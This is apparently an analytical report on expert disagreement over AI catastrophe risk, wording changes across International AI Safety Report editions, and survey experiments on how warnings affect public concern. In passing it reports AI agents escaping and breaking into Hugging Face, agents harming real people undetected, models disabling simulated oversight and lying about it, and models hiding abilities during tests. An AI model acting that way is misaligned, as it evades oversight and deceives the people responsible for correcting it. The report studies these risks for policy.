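### Four disputes

Experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, how likely one is, when it might happen and what governments should do now. An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, someone who expects a disaster in 2090 may think rules written today would be useless by then, while someone who thinks a disaster very unlikely may still want precautions against it.

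According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, believes the probability of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues give two arguments for such views. One is that AI systems will never develop the abilities needed to cause such a catastrophe, and the other is that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 counts against the second argument, since OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had escaped. It is much weaker evidence against the first, because those agents were nowhere near able to overpower humanity.

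The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) sets out a mathematical argument used by experts who think humans could lose control of AI. In simplified models of agents that pursue goals, an agent can achieve most goals more reliably if nobody can interfere with it, so most goals give it a reason to avoid oversight. However, some of the main mathematical models treat every goal that training might produce as equally likely, whereas developers try to produce particular goals. It is also unclear whether today's AI models have goals in the sense the mathematics requires. The argument therefore gives stronger support to the claim that a loss of control is possible than to the claim that it is likely.

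Expert estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe cover almost the whole range from zero to 100 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, puts the risk of extinction at 50 per cent, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which took the figure from a list on Wikipedia. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent. These figures are hard to compare because each person may have a different outcome and deadline in mind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that an improbable event can be just as worrying as a probable one if it is severe enough. LeCun could accept that principle and remain unworried, since the severity of an event doesn't matter if its probability is zero.

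The sceptics on timing include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argued that AI would transform society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They considered catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. In September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that it faced an "unprecedented threat", and cited what AI agents had done "in recent months". The incidents of that summer show that AI agents can already do harm, but they don't refute the essay's argument about how fast society changes.

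The fourth dispute is about policy. Bengio wants governments to license frontier AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, and they fear that drastic restrictions could make things worse. Others expect AI to replace humanity and don't object. The 2025 edition quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who believes that "we should not resist succession".

Experts who are more worried about catastrophe do not always support a particular rule more strongly. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion and compulsory audits would cost £1 billion. One expert thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent and that audits would halve it. On her estimates, audits would prevent £5 billion of damage on average, so they are worth the money. Another thinks the chance is 50 per cent but that audits would reduce it by only a thousandth. On his estimates, they would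 prevent £500 million of damage on average, which is less than they cost. He should therefore oppose the audits, probably in favour of something stricter, even though he thinks catastrophe is fifty times as likely as she does.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the best-known survey of expert opinion, for which the AI Impacts project questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The survey asked some participants what probability they put on future AI advances causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Other participants saw one of two variants. The first asked about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the second added a deadline of 100 years.

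The 1,321 researchers who answered the basic question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. Between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave a chance above 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question.

The typical AI researcher put the risk at one in twenty, but almost half put it above one in ten. A minister who wanted to reassure people could accurately cite the first figure, and a campaigner could accurately cite the second.

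The survey mostly measured the second dispute, how likely a catastrophe is. Only one variant of the question covered timing, and its deadline of 100 years is too distant to help a government decide what to do before the next election. The questions also combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the answers don't show how many researchers expected people to die.

Newer surveys have asked different questions or different people. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* examined why experts' estimates differ so widely, and found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Some sceptics may therefore not have heard the best arguments. But people who are already worried may also be more likely to read about safety, in which case teaching the sceptics would change fewer minds.

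The other is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of people who attended an event about existential risk at Harvard. Before the event, they gave a mean probability of 50.5 per cent in answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey, about three times the researchers' mean. This doesn't show that expert opinion had shifted, because the participants had chosen to attend and were not a sample of AI researchers. The question had also changed slightly, and participants picked from ranges such as 40 to 60 per cent instead of writing a number. AI had improved a great deal between the two surveys, and the effect of that can't be separated from the effects of these other differences. Neither survey measured what AI researchers as a group thought in 2026.

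### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The result was an interim report in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Governments nominated advisers for each report, but the writers had the final say on the content.

In the first two versions, the disclaimer also states that the text does not represent the views of the chair. The 2026 version softens this to "does not necessarily represent". Quoting the report as Bengio's opinion is therefore the same kind of mistake as quoting it as Britain's.

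Thirty countries nominated panel members for the 2025 full edition, including the United States, which chose a Commerce Department official. Bengio and colleagues list 29 for the 2026 full edition. The only change is the absence of the United States, which the 2026 edition doesn't explain. American influence over the wording was limited in any case, but an American official could more easily dismiss a report that no American nominee had reviewed.

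The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) took no input from companies, to avoid conflicts of interest. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta helped review both later editions, and OpenAI joined them in 2026. Companies know things about their models that outsiders don't, but they also have a commercial interest in how the risks are described.

Panel members who still disagreed with the interim report could have their objections printed at the end. Only Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland did. He thought the tone "excessively negative" and feared that readers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might make the report less useful to policymakers. Neither later edition lists a dissent section in its table of contents, so it is harder to tell whether the panel came to agree or its disagreements became less visible.

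The contributors did not all think alike. Hinton and Narayanan were senior advisers to all or most of the series, and Kapoor was one of the writers of the two full editions. When the reports describe what "some experts" think, those experts may include other contributors.

### Changes in the wording on loss of control

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it means | Society can "no longer meaningfully constrain" some AI agents | AI operates outside anyone's control, with "no clear path" to regaining it | Regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" |
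| Today's systems | "No significant loss of control risk" | Too weak to pose the risk, with "modest" progress towards the necessary abilities | "Early signs" of those abilities, but not at the level needed |
| What experts think | Implausible, likely, or a "low-likelihood" risk worth considering because of its severity | Implausible, likely, or a "modest-likelihood" risk that warrants attention because of its severity | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention because of its severity |

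The description of current systems became more worrying with each account, as researchers gathered more evidence. By 2026, that evidence included laboratory tests in which models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so.

The International AI Safety Report has changed its description of expert opinion on loss of control in ways that are hard to justify. In 2025 it replaced "low-likelihood" with "modest-likelihood", which suggests a small increase, but the sentence cites no new survey. The 2026 edition reduced three groups of experts to two. The second group now includes both a researcher who thinks a loss of control will probably happen and one who puts the chance at 2 per cent but considers that too high, so a minister reading the summary would not learn that any expert considers it probable.

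The 2025 edition also mixes up likelihood and timing. Its executive summary describes opinions on a loss of control "within the next several years", but the key points of its chapter on loss of control list the same three opinions without a deadline. An expert who expected humanity to lose control in 2045 would be counted among those who find it implausible in the summary, but among those who find it likely in the chapter.

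Bengio et al. also changed how they described the one-sentence statement on extinction. In 2024, they noted that several hundred AI researchers had signed it "without explicitly referring to loss of control". In 2025, they wrote that loss of control was "among the concerns" that had led people to sign. The later description may well be true of many signatories, but the statement itself had not changed, and it does not include any signatory's reasons for signing.

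A yearly report can also fall behind the technology. The 2025 edition was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done well on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had thought was out of reach. He added a note at the front saying that AI had become more capable since the team wrote its risk assessments.

Partly for this reason, the team issued two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025. The first covered new capabilities, according to the foreword to the second (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). The second covered technical safeguards and risk management, according to the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025). These updates helped, but the next full edition also became outdated quickly. In February 2026 it reported that AI agents "reliably fail on longer tasks" and lose track of their progress. Five months later, British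 testers discovered that some of their agents had been acting against real people for days.

### The evidence dilemma

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of making policy before experts agree. AI may improve faster than researchers can gather evidence about its dangers. A government that waits for strong evidence may act too late, but one that acts without it may choose the wrong policy.

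A government that wants to stop AI models from hiding dangerous abilities during tests could require every company to use the best test available today. If the test turns out to be poor, companies will spend years passing it, and the public will feel safer than it is. If the government waits for a better test, a company may release a dangerous model in the meantime.

The International AI Safety Report described the dilemma of acting on limited evidence slightly differently in 2026 than in 2025. The 2025 edition warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary" and that delay might "even make mitigation impossible". The 2026 introduction said that early measures might be "ineffective or even harmful", while waiting "can leave societies vulnerable". The newer wording makes acting early sound worse and waiting sound less disastrous, even though the evidence that models could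 undermine oversight had grown. The shift may not have been intentional, but an official looking for a reason to delay would find the later version more helpful.

Governments can reduce the dilemma in at least two ways, which differ in who bears the burden of proof. A government can agree in advance to impose certain safeguards if a model shows a certain ability, or it can require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. The first approach is less restrictive if the danger never appears, but it depends on tests that reveal the danger in time. Bengio and colleagues warn that models are getting better at telling tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until the model is already on sale. The second approach works better when tests are poor, because an inconclusive result counts against release, but it may also keep harmless models off the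 market for a long time.

Companies have already faced a version of this choice. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, even though nobody had shown that the models would provide such help. This was fairly easy because a company can relax a safeguard later if better tests show it is unnecessary.

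The dilemma is less difficult when decisions are easy to reverse. Parliament can repeal a pointless reporting requirement next year, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are on thousands of computers. In November 2026, the British institute's directors warned of a further problem with self-improving AI, that clear evidence might arrive only after the process had begun. If so, a government that waits for proof will be too late to prevent it.

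### The Singapore Consensus

Experts who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on what to study. In April 2025, Singapore brought together researchers, companies and officials to choose priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), acknowledges that experts have no consensus on how likely a loss of control is, and quotes the International AI Safety Report on the range of opinions.

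More than 100 people from 13 countries took part in the second meeting, in May 2026, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes the outcome as a "scientific consensus" on research priorities and "not a policy document". For loss of control, the priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems. The contributors also want researchers to measure how far companies have automated AI research.

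A sceptic and a pessimist can both support this research, since each expects the results to prove them right. Competitors also give up fairly little by sharing it. The document compares AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. Agreement on policy would be harder to reach, because a rule such as a compulsory pause would cost some of the contributors a lot of money.

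Casper and Mindermann are more definite about some dangers than about loss of control. They warn that a major AI-assisted biological attack "may be possible within months or years". This wording leaves the probability open but gives a timeframe, whereas the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report mostly presented timing as disputed.

The title of the Singapore Consensus may overstate how much experts agree. The organisers based the first draft on the International AI Safety Report and other research and revised it after several rounds of comments, but they did not report a vote. Researchers who think AI safety is a waste of time were also less likely to attend the meeting. Bengio sat on the steering committee, and several contributors had worked on his report, so agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation.

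The document acknowledges that research is not enough. It notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers also need stronger incentives to use them. It says much less about what those incentives should be.

### False balance and false consensus

*False balance* means presenting two views as evenly matched when the evidence or the experts clearly favour one. A broadcaster who invites one doctor to defend vaccines and another to attack them creates a false balance if nearly all doctors support vaccines. *False consensus* means presenting experts as agreeing when many do not.

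False balance is harder to detect in AI than in medicine because nobody has decades of data on AI catastrophes. Still, dividing researchers into "some experts" and "others" could easily mislead. The 2026 edition cites four works for the view that catastrophic outcomes are implausible and six for the view that extinction is plausible, which might suggest that experts are divided roughly in half. In the 2023 survey, however, the median answer was 5 per cent, and many researchers gave answers close to neither zero nor certainty. If 5 per cent is enough to "merit attention", the experts who consider extinction plausible could far outnumber those who consider catastrophe implausible. The survey had no question about how much risk merits attention, so this is a guess.

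Readers can judge official statements more fairly by comparing them with what experts thought at the time. Three examples follow, from 2024, 2025 and 2026.

In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote that concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers". A month earlier, Grace and colleagues had published the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, in which at least four in ten respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment above 10 per cent. The committee was therefore too dismissive if it meant the chance of this ever happening. But its own forecasts covered three and ten years, and the survey had no question about periods that short, so the committee may have been right that a disaster was very unlikely before 2034. The survey offers no guidance on whether the subject should "distract policymakers",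 which is a question about policy.

On loss of control, the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 found "broad consensus that current general-purpose AI lacks the capabilities to pose this risk". This seems to match expert opinion, since people who thought AI would never be dangerous could agree with it, as could people who feared the models of 2030. The interim report had described similar agreement eight months earlier. No large survey tested the claim, though, and it was based on a reading of the research and comments from the report's panel, not on a count of expert views. It also applied only to the models of that winter, so repeating it a year later without checking would have been a mistake.

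On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister's office announced that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Experts had become more worried by then. In July, Casper and Mindermann had described models that undermine control as "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and as an early warning of loss of control. But the government's own testers were "highly uncertain" about what would happen, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had declined to predict a severe loss of control. The announcement therefore expressed more certainty than either group had, though no more alarm than Bengio or Hinton. It would imply a false consensus if it were meant to describe all expert opinion. It is less objectionable as the prime minister's own judgement, provided that readers can tell that it is one.

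The judgement on this last sentence is the least certain, because it relies on what a few organisations published, and the 2023 survey is too old to show whether most AI researchers agreed with them. A new survey could cover each of the four disputes separately, with deadlines of five or ten years, but it would still measure opinions about an event that has never happened. The interim report of 2024 sensibly warns that expert opinion can provide guidance but "cannot replace research".

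## Effects of framing on concern and policy support

Officials who warn about AI usually want their audience to do something, such as accept a new law or update a hospital's software. Several studies have looked at how people respond to warnings about AI, but they mostly used newspaper-style headlines, campaign messages and focus-group scripts rather than government texts.

### How a survey experiment works

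A survey experiment can test whether reading about human extinction makes people more worried about AI. A computer randomly assigns participants either to read about extinction or to join a control group that reads something else or nothing, and everyone answers the same questions. With enough participants, the groups are much alike at the start, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text probably caused the difference. Questioning people who already read such articles is less reliable because they may have been worried to begin with.

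Many researchers also preregister their experiments, which means they publish their hypotheses before collecting data. Otherwise they could make dozens of comparisons and report only the ones that worked.

The Harvard survey of March 2026 did not use random assignment, which makes its results harder to interpret. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and the audience. Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the average probability attendees gave for extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

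The talk may well have persuaded some attendees. But Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after an hour with the speaker. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If many of them were unimpressed and left, the average change among the rest makes the event look more persuasive than it was. The organisers could have run a much stronger test by admitting half of the applicants by lottery and surveying all the applicants afterwards.

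### Concern, agreement and action

A text about AI can affect how worried people are, which policies they support and what they are willing to do, apart from whether they trust its writer. These outcomes may not change together. Someone who expects AI to escape human control may do nothing because they think nothing would help. Another person may want every powerful AI system to have an off switch simply because other machines have one. A third may protest against a data centre because of the noise, without having any opinion about AI.

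In July 2023, 70 per cent of American voters in a YouGov poll agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction that von der Leyen later read to the European Parliament. Few people have protested about the risk. PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is a little unfair, since signing a petition takes less effort than going to a protest, but it shows how little can be learned from an opinion poll about what people will do.

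### The distraction argument

Some critics think that warnings about catastrophe do harm even if they are sincere. In 2023 the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The argument behind this complaint has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have limited attention for the dangers of AI.
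2. Talk of catastrophe takes up some of that attention.
3. Therefore present harms, such as biased software and faked videos, get less attention than they otherwise would.

The conclusion that talk of extinction draws attention away from job losses follows only if people's total attention to AI stays the same. Suppose a woman reads about AI for 10 minutes a week, all of it about job losses. If a speech about extinction takes up three of those minutes, she spends seven on job losses. But the speech might interest her enough that she starts reading about AI for 20 minutes a week, perhaps 12 of them about job losses.

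The argument could be true of governments but not of the public, or the reverse. For example, voters might worry about biased hiring software as much as ever while a ministry moves the staff who worked on that issue to another one.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mostly addresses claims about institutions, namely that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer the conversation towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. It found little evidence for any of these claims. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, for example, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. As for laws, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic harms,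 and President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses.

Risto Uuk, one of the paper's writers, works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, so he has a stake in the answer. The team concedes that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from a model's training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Their examples show that governments did not abandon present harms, but not whether governments would have done more about them if nobody had mentioned extinction. The British government's later decision to drop bias from the AI Security Institute's work is harder to reconcile with their view, because an institution with limited staff stopped working on a present harm. This supports the premise that attention is limited. But the government dropped bias in favour of crime and national security, not extinction, so the case does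 not support the premise that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms.

To test the claim about governments properly, researchers would have to compare budgets, staff and laws over several years, because surveys of the public can't measure these.

### What headlines do to readers

The best test of the claim about the public is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Some read five headlines, with opening lines, about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York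 Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows the effects of the existential headlines. The first experiment used a 1-to-5 scale and the second a 1-to-10 scale, while the third used both for capability.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
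|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 | | +0.25 (five-point scale); +0.31, uncertain (ten-point scale) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 | | +0.12 and +0.14, both uncertain |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, uncertain |
| Impact of immediate harm | | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, uncertain |

"Uncertain" means that chance could easily explain the result after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 preregistered hypotheses. By the usual standard in social science, about one false hypothesis in 20 looks true by chance, so three or four would probably have looked true even if all 69 were false.

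Headlines about existential risk made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, the same as if 28 in every hundred readers had moved up one point and the rest had not moved. Most ratings of immediate harm rose slightly or barely changed, whereas they would have fallen if the headlines had distracted readers from those harms.

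The exception is the rating of how much immediate harms would matter, which fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in the second experiment. This result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The paper's title, which says that such narratives "do not distract", therefore slightly overstates the finding. Its text says more carefully that the evidence for distraction is not consistent. Hoes was similarly careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

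The experiments also don't settle whether attention is limited, because participants rated each danger separately and could give high marks to all of them. Newspaper editors and parliaments have to choose which issues to put first. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, but their article concentrates on the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting may also affect people differently from three years of news coverage.

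*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals. It leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

### Which dangers make people want to act

Campaigners want to know what gets people to sign a petition or write to a politician. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared 18 short messages about AI on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person answered 15 such questions, seeing each message about three times.

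Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and that messages about existential risk came last. They say in their summary that this was true "across all demographics", but existential risk came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Three psychological explanations have been offered: people avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. All three are plausible, but the message test measured only which messages people preferred, so it can't distinguish between them.

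A message can rank last and still be compelling, because the ranking only compares messages with one another. The test had no control group, so it can't show whether a message about extinction makes people more likely to act, less likely or neither. Participants also didn't have to take any action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. The message people find most compelling may therefore not be the one that gets them to act.

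Some evidence for this comes from Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, its preregistered, randomised trial of March 2026 measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. These are four of the scores on its index:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
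| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction again came last, but jobs scored much lower than environmental damage, which the American test did not include. The top harm scored exactly 100, so the researchers probably scaled the others against it, and a score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of readers acted. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, but the post does not break this figure down by harm.

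The trial also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This does not establish that making people angry would lead them to act, because the researchers randomly assigned only the texts. People who get angry about AI may be more likely to sign petitions anyway.

The figures need some caution because the post sometimes misreports other research. It credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that extinction leaves no hero or victim to root for, but their point was about personal experience. It also cites the Seismic Foundation, which helped to produce the American message test, as finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. However, Trippenbach, who works at the foundation, and his colleagues wrote that such concern was holding steady at around 60 per cent.

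Messages about extinction may work poorly partly because of how people usually describe it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an earlier experiment with stories drafted by ChatGPT, which suggested that vivid stories work well, particularly if they "put a human face to the risks". That is difficult when the risk is the death of eight billion people. In the American test, however, a message's theme mattered more than its style.

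### The Hugging Face story in focus groups

In summer 2026 the American research firm Engagious tried to make catastrophic AI risk more believable by running two rounds of dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial to show how they feel about a script as they hear it. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

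In July the script cited warnings from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. The firm says the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering.

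This result does not show that the story caused the change. Nobody assigned people to the two scripts at random, and the firm had also changed other parts of the script. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is "dehumanizing", and it admitted that the dangers sounded like science fiction. The groups may also have differed from one month to the next. An experiment could test the story's effect by giving everyone the same script and including the break-in for a random half.

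The firm was also looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and its summary does not name the client. The firm wrote that the opposing script, which promised great benefits from AI, contained "a wide variety of weak arguments", so the safety script might still lose to one with stronger arguments.

Even if the story persuades people, it may lead them to believe more than the evidence supports. The UN's scientific panel thought the break-in was partly due to neglected cybersecurity, which is a much less frightening explanation than an AI system with aims of its own. A focus group that hears only about the escape and the deception has little chance to consider that explanation.

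### One poll and many majorities

The answers people give in a poll depend on the options they are offered. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which does polling and research to inform policymakers, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June, a month before the Hugging Face break-in. It asked about government oversight of advanced AI in eight ways.

| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
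|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation? | 78% | 8% |
| Support mandatory safety testing before release? | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI's opportunities? | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch? | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review? | 65% | 22% |
| Support a formal review process before release? | 65% | 19% |
| Standards led by government, or by companies? | 62% | 24% |
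| Support federal national security testing? | 59% | 23% |

Oversight was the more popular answer to every question, by at least five to two. The institute calls the eight questions "framings" and attributes the range from 59 to 78 per cent to wording, but several of them ask about different policies. A voter could consistently want mandatory standards and want companies to write them, so part of the gap between 78 and 62 per cent comes from differences between the policies.

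The two questions about testing come closer to comparing frames. Mandatory *safety* testing had 71 per cent support, and *national security* testing had 59 per cent. Support for national security testing was 16 points lower among Democrats but only seven points lower among Republicans. This may be because Democrats like the language of security less, at least under a Republican president. But only the first question said that the tests would be mandatory and take place before release, so the poll cannot show whether this is the reason.

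Support for a ban varied much more than support for oversight. The institute asked about temporarily banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban, but only 21 per cent did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. A campaigner could quote the first figure and an AI company the second, and either would mislead if quoted without the alternative that respondents were offered.

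Support for banning a local data centre also fell, from 57 to 38 per cent, when voters could instead choose a data centre whose AI systems had to follow safety rules. The wording of the ban was identical both times.

The highest figures came from statements that voters could agree or disagree with. Of those asked, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82 per cent thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, and neither of these mentioned a drawback. A third statement, which 84 per cent agreed with, said both that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it, so voters who accepted only one of these claims could not answer accurately.

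Even so, the majorities are too large for wording alone to explain. They are also consistent with a British survey of more than 3,500 people by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes. According to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*, 72 per cent of respondents said that laws would make them more comfortable with AI.

### Who ran the studies

Most of these studies came from organisations that want the public to do something about AI risk.

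| Study | Who ran it | What they wanted to find out | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Political scientists in Zurich | Whether talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms | Randomised, with a control group |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | The Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State | How to mobilise the public on AI risk | Choice of best and worst messages, no control group |
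| Social Change Lab's trial | A research group on protest movements | Which AI harms make people willing to act | Randomised |
| Engagious | A research firm, for an unnamed client | How to win support for safety rules | Focus groups |
| AI Policy Institute | A polling and research group | Which AI policies voters prefer | Opinion poll |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | The speaker and the moderator | Whether the event changed people's views | Before-and-after survey, no control group |

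A study by campaigners can still be sound, since campaigners waste money if they are wrong about what works. Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last in their test. However, they ran the test to support an argument for talking about everyday harms.

In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a proposal on Manifund for experiments of this sort, Social Change Lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders could "use immediately". Its donors the previous year included the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund. A climate charity might welcome environmental damage coming first, but preregistration makes it harder for researchers to arrange such a result.

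### Weak messages and strong majorities

Messages about extinction did badly in tests, but this is consistent with more than four in five American voters wanting an off switch, because the tests compared themes with each other while the poll measured support for a policy. Suppose that 860 out of 1,000 people want an off switch, and that a text about extinction would get 50 of the 1,000 to sign a petition while one about data centres would get 150. Extinction would be a much weaker message than data centres, even though most of the group supported the switch.

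Engagious also found in its July groups that participants supported six policies to control AI, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Some may have been thinking about fraud, their children or power bills. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but were willing to accept particular rules.

Support for controls on AI is broad, but few people seem to feel strongly about the issue. The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in 2025, and they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. A government could therefore ignore an 80 per cent majority without losing many votes, at least until AI affects something people care about more.

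The best message therefore depends on what officials want. A minister seeking support for a law on off switches may not need to mention extinction, because most voters already agree with such a law. Warning that a catastrophe is possible is likely to have a small effect on whether people believe it, probably without making them less worried about deepfakes. A minister who wants people to protest would do better to talk about issues that affect them more directly.

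These findings assume that people respond to officials as they do to headlines and campaign messages, which is far from certain. A prime minister gets far more coverage than a campaign group, can propose a law in the same speech as the warning, and belongs to a party that half the audience may dislike. The July dial tests suggest that the speaker matters, since liberals found the warnings from three AI executives fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

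## Effects of framing on trust

How people respond to an official warning about AI depends partly on whether they trust the official. But "trust" is a vague word here, because someone who reads such a warning can trust or distrust at least four things:

- AI systems, to work as they should
- AI companies, to be competent and to put safety before profit
- the government as a regulator, to be able and willing to control those companies
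- the government as a source of information, to tell people accurately what it knows

Suppose a minister tells Parliament that government testers have found a chatbot giving criminals working instructions for breaking into hospital computers. She adds that the company has known for three months and kept selling it, and that the government has no legal power to intervene. A voter might reasonably trust the chatbot, the company and the government as a regulator less, but trust the minister's word more because she admitted something embarrassing. If the company had found the flaw itself and reported it the same day, the voter might trust the company more and its chatbot less.

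A fall in trust isn't always a failure of communication, since a voter who stops trusting a chatbot may also be better informed than before. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on chatbots and health information, starts from a similar idea. Some participants saw only a generic disclaimer. Others saw warnings that were either general or specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the errors arise. The researchers predicted that fuller warnings would lower trust in the chatbot but make people more confident in deciding whether to rely on it.

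### Surveys of trust and AI

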